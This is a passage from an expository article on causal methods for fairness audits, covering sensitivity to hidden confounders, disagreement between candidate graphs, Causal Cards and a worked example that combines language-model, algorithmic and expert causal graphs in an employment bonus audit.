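They tested LD3 on COMPAS records for 6,150 Black and white defendants. At all three significance levels, it found a direct effect of race on the risk score but no significant direct effect on actual reoffending. PC and LDECC, which is a local method like LD3, also found the effect on the score, but their results for reoffending switched between a highly significant effect and none, depending on the settings. On US liver transplant records from 2017 to 2022, LD3 consistently found a direct effect of sex on whether a patient received a liver. PC's graph of the same data showed weight causing sex and blood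 type causing age.

Stability across settings is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that LD3's assumptions hold. The main assumption is that the records include every direct cause of the outcome. The COMPAS score depends on factors that aren't in the file, and Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that missing causes could account for some of the effect. Noisy records break the same assumption. When one recorded grade in ten is wrong, the records lack the actual grade, which is a direct cause of the bonus. With 10,000 employees, LD3's last step would probably then report a false direct arrow from marriage to the bonus.

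### Allowing for causes that nobody recorded

Graphs over the recorded columns cannot include a cause that was not recorded, however many graphs the auditor compares. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong such a cause would have to be to change the finding. The auditor assumes a strength for the hidden cause, recalculates the effect, and increases the strength until the effect disappears. An expert then judges whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

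Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply this to predictors. Their first example predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test. To make the prediction fair by race, it uses only the part of each score that the assumed causes don't explain. If something hidden, such as family income, affects both scores, these leftover parts are correlated and the method calculates them wrongly. For a given limit on the correlation, Kilbertus and colleagues find the largest possible value of

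average of [prediction − prediction with race changed]²

In the law school data, this worst case jumped at small correlations, then rose slowly until the correlation reached about 0.9. It always stayed below the unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues calculated for two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, for the ordinary predictors, they measured the distance from the fair predictor's output rather than the change when a person's race changes. The curve is more useful to an auditor because it shows how much hidden confounding the fairness claim can withstand.

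*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) bounds the quantities that an audit reports: the direct effect, the indirect effect and the part due to confounders. The bounds depend on Γ, a limit on how far the hidden factors of people with the attribute may differ from those of everyone with the same recorded background. Γ = 1 allows no difference, and larger values allow more. The table gives the bounds for three predictors on simulated data with a hidden cause of both the attribute and the outcome.

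| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy only | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Trained to be fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Trained to be fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The finding in the first row holds because the whole range for the direct effect is above zero, even though the hidden cause makes its size uncertain. The second row shows that a predictor can pass an ordinary fairness check and still have a direct effect.

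Schröder and colleagues also predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders from a survey of US prisoners. The ordinary predictor gave non-white offenders much longer sentences than white offenders, while the worst-case predictor gave both groups similar sentences. Nobody knows the true effects. The survey leaves out everyone who avoided prison, and no value of Γ in this model represents that omission.

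### How much the graph itself varies

Valério and colleagues, who run a discovery algorithm on resampled data, offer a summary of the disagreement between the resulting graphs. They calculate the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of resamples that produced graph i. If all 100 resamples give the same graph, H is zero. If 80 give one graph and 20 another, it is 0.72 bits. They also calculate it for just the attribute and the variables it affects, since disagreement elsewhere hardly matters to the verdict. The same collection of graphs gives a margin of error for the share of decisions that switch when the attribute changes. An auditor could then report, for instance, that 8% of decisions switch, give or take 3 points due to the graph. As their own simulation with a forbidden arrow showed, though, a wrong constraint can make this margin too small.

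The effect of a remedy can also depend on the graph. Monjezi and colleagues tested eight common recommendations for fair machine learning, such as deleting the sensitive attribute. For each dataset, they listed the possible graphs, fitted equations to them, generated artificial records and trained models on those records. They searched for two graphs under which the same recommendation had opposite effects. On the Adult data, deleting gender reduced the difference between men's and women's true-positive rates by 0.13 under one graph and increased it by 0.09 under another. They also found such pairs in most cases for two methods that adjust a model's decisions after training.

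The direction of the arrows probably doesn't explain these results. With flexible enough equations, every graph in an equivalence class can reproduce the same data, and true-positive rates depend only on the data and the model. The opposite effects must therefore come from something other than arrow direction, such as the simple equations that Monjezi and colleagues imposed or the varying arrow strengths they tried. On average, they kept only 46% of the artificial records from GES's graphs of Adult, because the rest were not close enough to the real data. The study is stronger evidence that these recommendations are fragile than that an unresolved arrow makes them so.

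### Causal Cards

A range is of little use if it disappears before the report reaches the people who act on it. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna and colleagues address this stage. Their concern is what they call causal authority, the weight an institution gives to a causal explanation when it assigns responsibility or justifies a decision. They want that weight to match the evidence, and set four requirements:

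- Analysts disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the finding.
- Others can challenge the finding when a defensible alternative graph contradicts it.
- "Unresolved" counts as a proper result.
- The strength of the claim, and of any action based on it, is in proportion to the evidence.

A Causal Card is a six-part form that accompanies the finding. It records the decision and the exact claim, the graphs considered, the important assumptions and omissions, how far the finding holds across the alternatives, a label, and the action taken in response. The label is "stable" if the finding persists across plausible alternatives, "assumption-sensitive" if it depends on a particular choice, and "unresolved" if the evidence cannot settle the claim. There are no numerical cut-offs. Each label applies to one claim rather than a whole graph, because some arrows in a graph may be better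 supported than others.

Zanna and colleagues fill in a card for the Adult data, using their graphs from PC, GES and FCI. The card lists missing influences on income, such as inherited wealth and unequal access to education, and notes that variables like occupation and marital status can be interpreted in more than one way. They label the result "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" because no path from a sensitive attribute to income is fully directed in all three graphs. They conclude that nobody should declare a discriminatory path present or absent based on one algorithm.

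That conclusion is sound, but the single label covers race, sex, age and marital status, which conflicts with the rule about separate claims. A separate card for sex would show that two algorithms supported a direct arrow to income and that FCI was inconclusive. A card for race would show that GES found no path. An auditor should probably treat these as different results, though agreement between two algorithms on the same records is still modest evidence.

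### From three kinds of graph to a labelled finding

No study has combined elicited, data-derived and expert graphs in a fairness audit of this kind, but the methods are compatible. An example is the version of the firm in which marriage also raises the chance of a bonus by 10 points within each grade. The auditor has only the records for 1,000 employees.

To collect the graphs, the auditor first fixes the claims to be tested, the models and the prompts. Three language models each answer five differently worded prompts, which produces 15 graphs. Twelve contain marriage → grade, grade → bonus and marriage → bonus, and the other three leave out marriage → bonus. The PC algorithm links all three pairs of variables but cannot direct any of the links, which leaves six possible graphs. The head of personnel, who has not seen the other graphs, draws grade → marriage and grade → bonus. She explains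 that people tend to marry after their first promotion and that managers don't consider marital status.

The auditor can narrow PC's six graphs to two because the bonus is decided last, after the firm has set grades and recorded marital status. Graphs without marriage → bonus imply that married and unmarried people in the same grade do equally well on bonuses. The records show a difference (p ≈ 0.01), so the auditor restores the arrow and asks the head of personnel what else might explain it. She suggests large client accounts, which aren't listed in the file.

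**Estimate the effects.** Only the direction between marriage and grade remains open:

| Effect on the chance of a bonus | Marriage → grade | Grade → marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Through promotion | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.10 |

**The auditor tests the estimates.** Allowing only for sampling error, the interval for the direct effect runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. A check of personnel contracts suggests that 1% of grades are wrong, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.092. If having a client account raises the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points, accounts would have to be 50 points more common among married people in the same grade to explain the whole estimated effect of 0.10. But a difference of about 15 points, which is plausible, would bring the lower end of the interval to zero.

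**Label each claim.** The card for this audit would contain four:

| Claim | Label | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Married people get more bonuses than unmarried people in the same grade | Stable | Report it |
| Managers favour married people when they award bonuses | Assumption-sensitive: accounts might explain it | Get the account records, and test managers with invented staff files |
| Marriage raises the chance of a bonus by 22 points | Assumption-sensitive: requires marriage → grade and no hidden cause | Don't report the figure alone |
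| Marriage helps people get promoted | Unresolved | Compare wedding and promotion dates |

The elicited graphs were useful here, although they didn't settle anything. Most contained the direct arrow that the head of personnel had left out, and they suggested that marriage might affect promotion. The auditor would have reported 22 points and a promotion problem from those graphs alone, but might never have looked at bonus decisions with only the expert's graph.

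If the account records show that married and unmarried people in the same grade have the same number of large accounts, the second claim becomes much stronger. If married people have more, the auditor has found another route and must ask how managers assign accounts.

### Fifteen graphs from one source

The most damaging objection is that agreement means little if the graphs share a source. In the Alzheimer's study, 14 of GoT-CD's 15 initial graphs lacked the arrow that carried the whole effect of sex. A rule that keeps whatever most graphs agree on would have reported, as a stable finding, that sex had no effect.

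Comparing several graphs helps much more when their errors are independent. Fifteen graphs with independent errors, each with a 50% chance of missing a real arrow, would all miss it about once in 33,000 cases. If the graphs merely repeated one model's errors, they would all miss it in half of all cases. Entropy would not reveal the problem, since it is zero when every graph makes the same mistake.

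Auditors can respond by counting each model once, however often they run it. They can also include every possible arrow from the protected attribute in at least one candidate graph, as the standard fairness model does. If the models omitted an arrow, auditors can then use the records to estimate how large its effect is. Adding arrows works less well when all the models give a variable the wrong role. For example, it would not help if they all treated family relationship as a background variable in the Adult data.

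### Ranges that excuse discrimination

The conditional view could also make it too easy to do nothing. An employer accused of discrimination can keep proposing graphs until the range includes zero, then present the "unresolved" result as an acquittal. Zanna and colleagues themselves expect some institutions to play down uncertainty when they want approval and to emphasise it when they want to postpone a remedy.

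They reply that an unresolved finding doesn't certify that a system is fair, and that a risk of serious harm can justify precautions before the evidence is complete. The response should depend on how severe and reversible the harm is. At the firm, hiding marital status from managers has almost no downside and can start at once, while a plan to promote 200 people can wait for the dates. A regulator could go further. If the employer refuses to release records that would narrow the range, the regulator could assume the end that is worse for the employer.

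Relying on one graph doesn't avoid the problem. If that graph lacks the relevant arrow, the audit reports an effect of exactly zero, which excuses the employer more completely than a wide range would. Nobody has tested whether the worry about delay is justified. Zanna and colleagues haven't studied how auditors or managers use Causal Cards, so we don't know whether a manager who reads "unresolved" looks for the missing evidence or closes the file.

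### Who decides which graphs are defensible

Adding a graph can only widen the range of estimates and removing one can only narrow it, so whoever chooses the graphs can influence the verdict. In the COMPAS data, for example, reversing one arrow changed the sign of the estimated indirect discrimination. Zanna and colleagues reject both relying on one unexamined graph and comparing arbitrary ones, but concede that they have no general rule for deciding which graphs to include. They base that decision on evidence, expertise and the purpose of the audit.

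Auditors can make this choice easier to check, even if they can't make it neutral. They can write down the grounds for excluding a graph before they estimate any effects, and publish the excluded graphs with the reasons. They can also state which arrow produces each end of the range. If they report "0.22 if people marry before promotion and 0.10 if they marry after it" instead of "between 0.10 and 0.22", readers can look up which came first rather than argue about statistics.

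The employer and the employees could also each propose a graph. A finding that holds under both would be hard for either side to dismiss. This approach works for disagreements about what causes what, but not for disagreements about which causal routes are justified.
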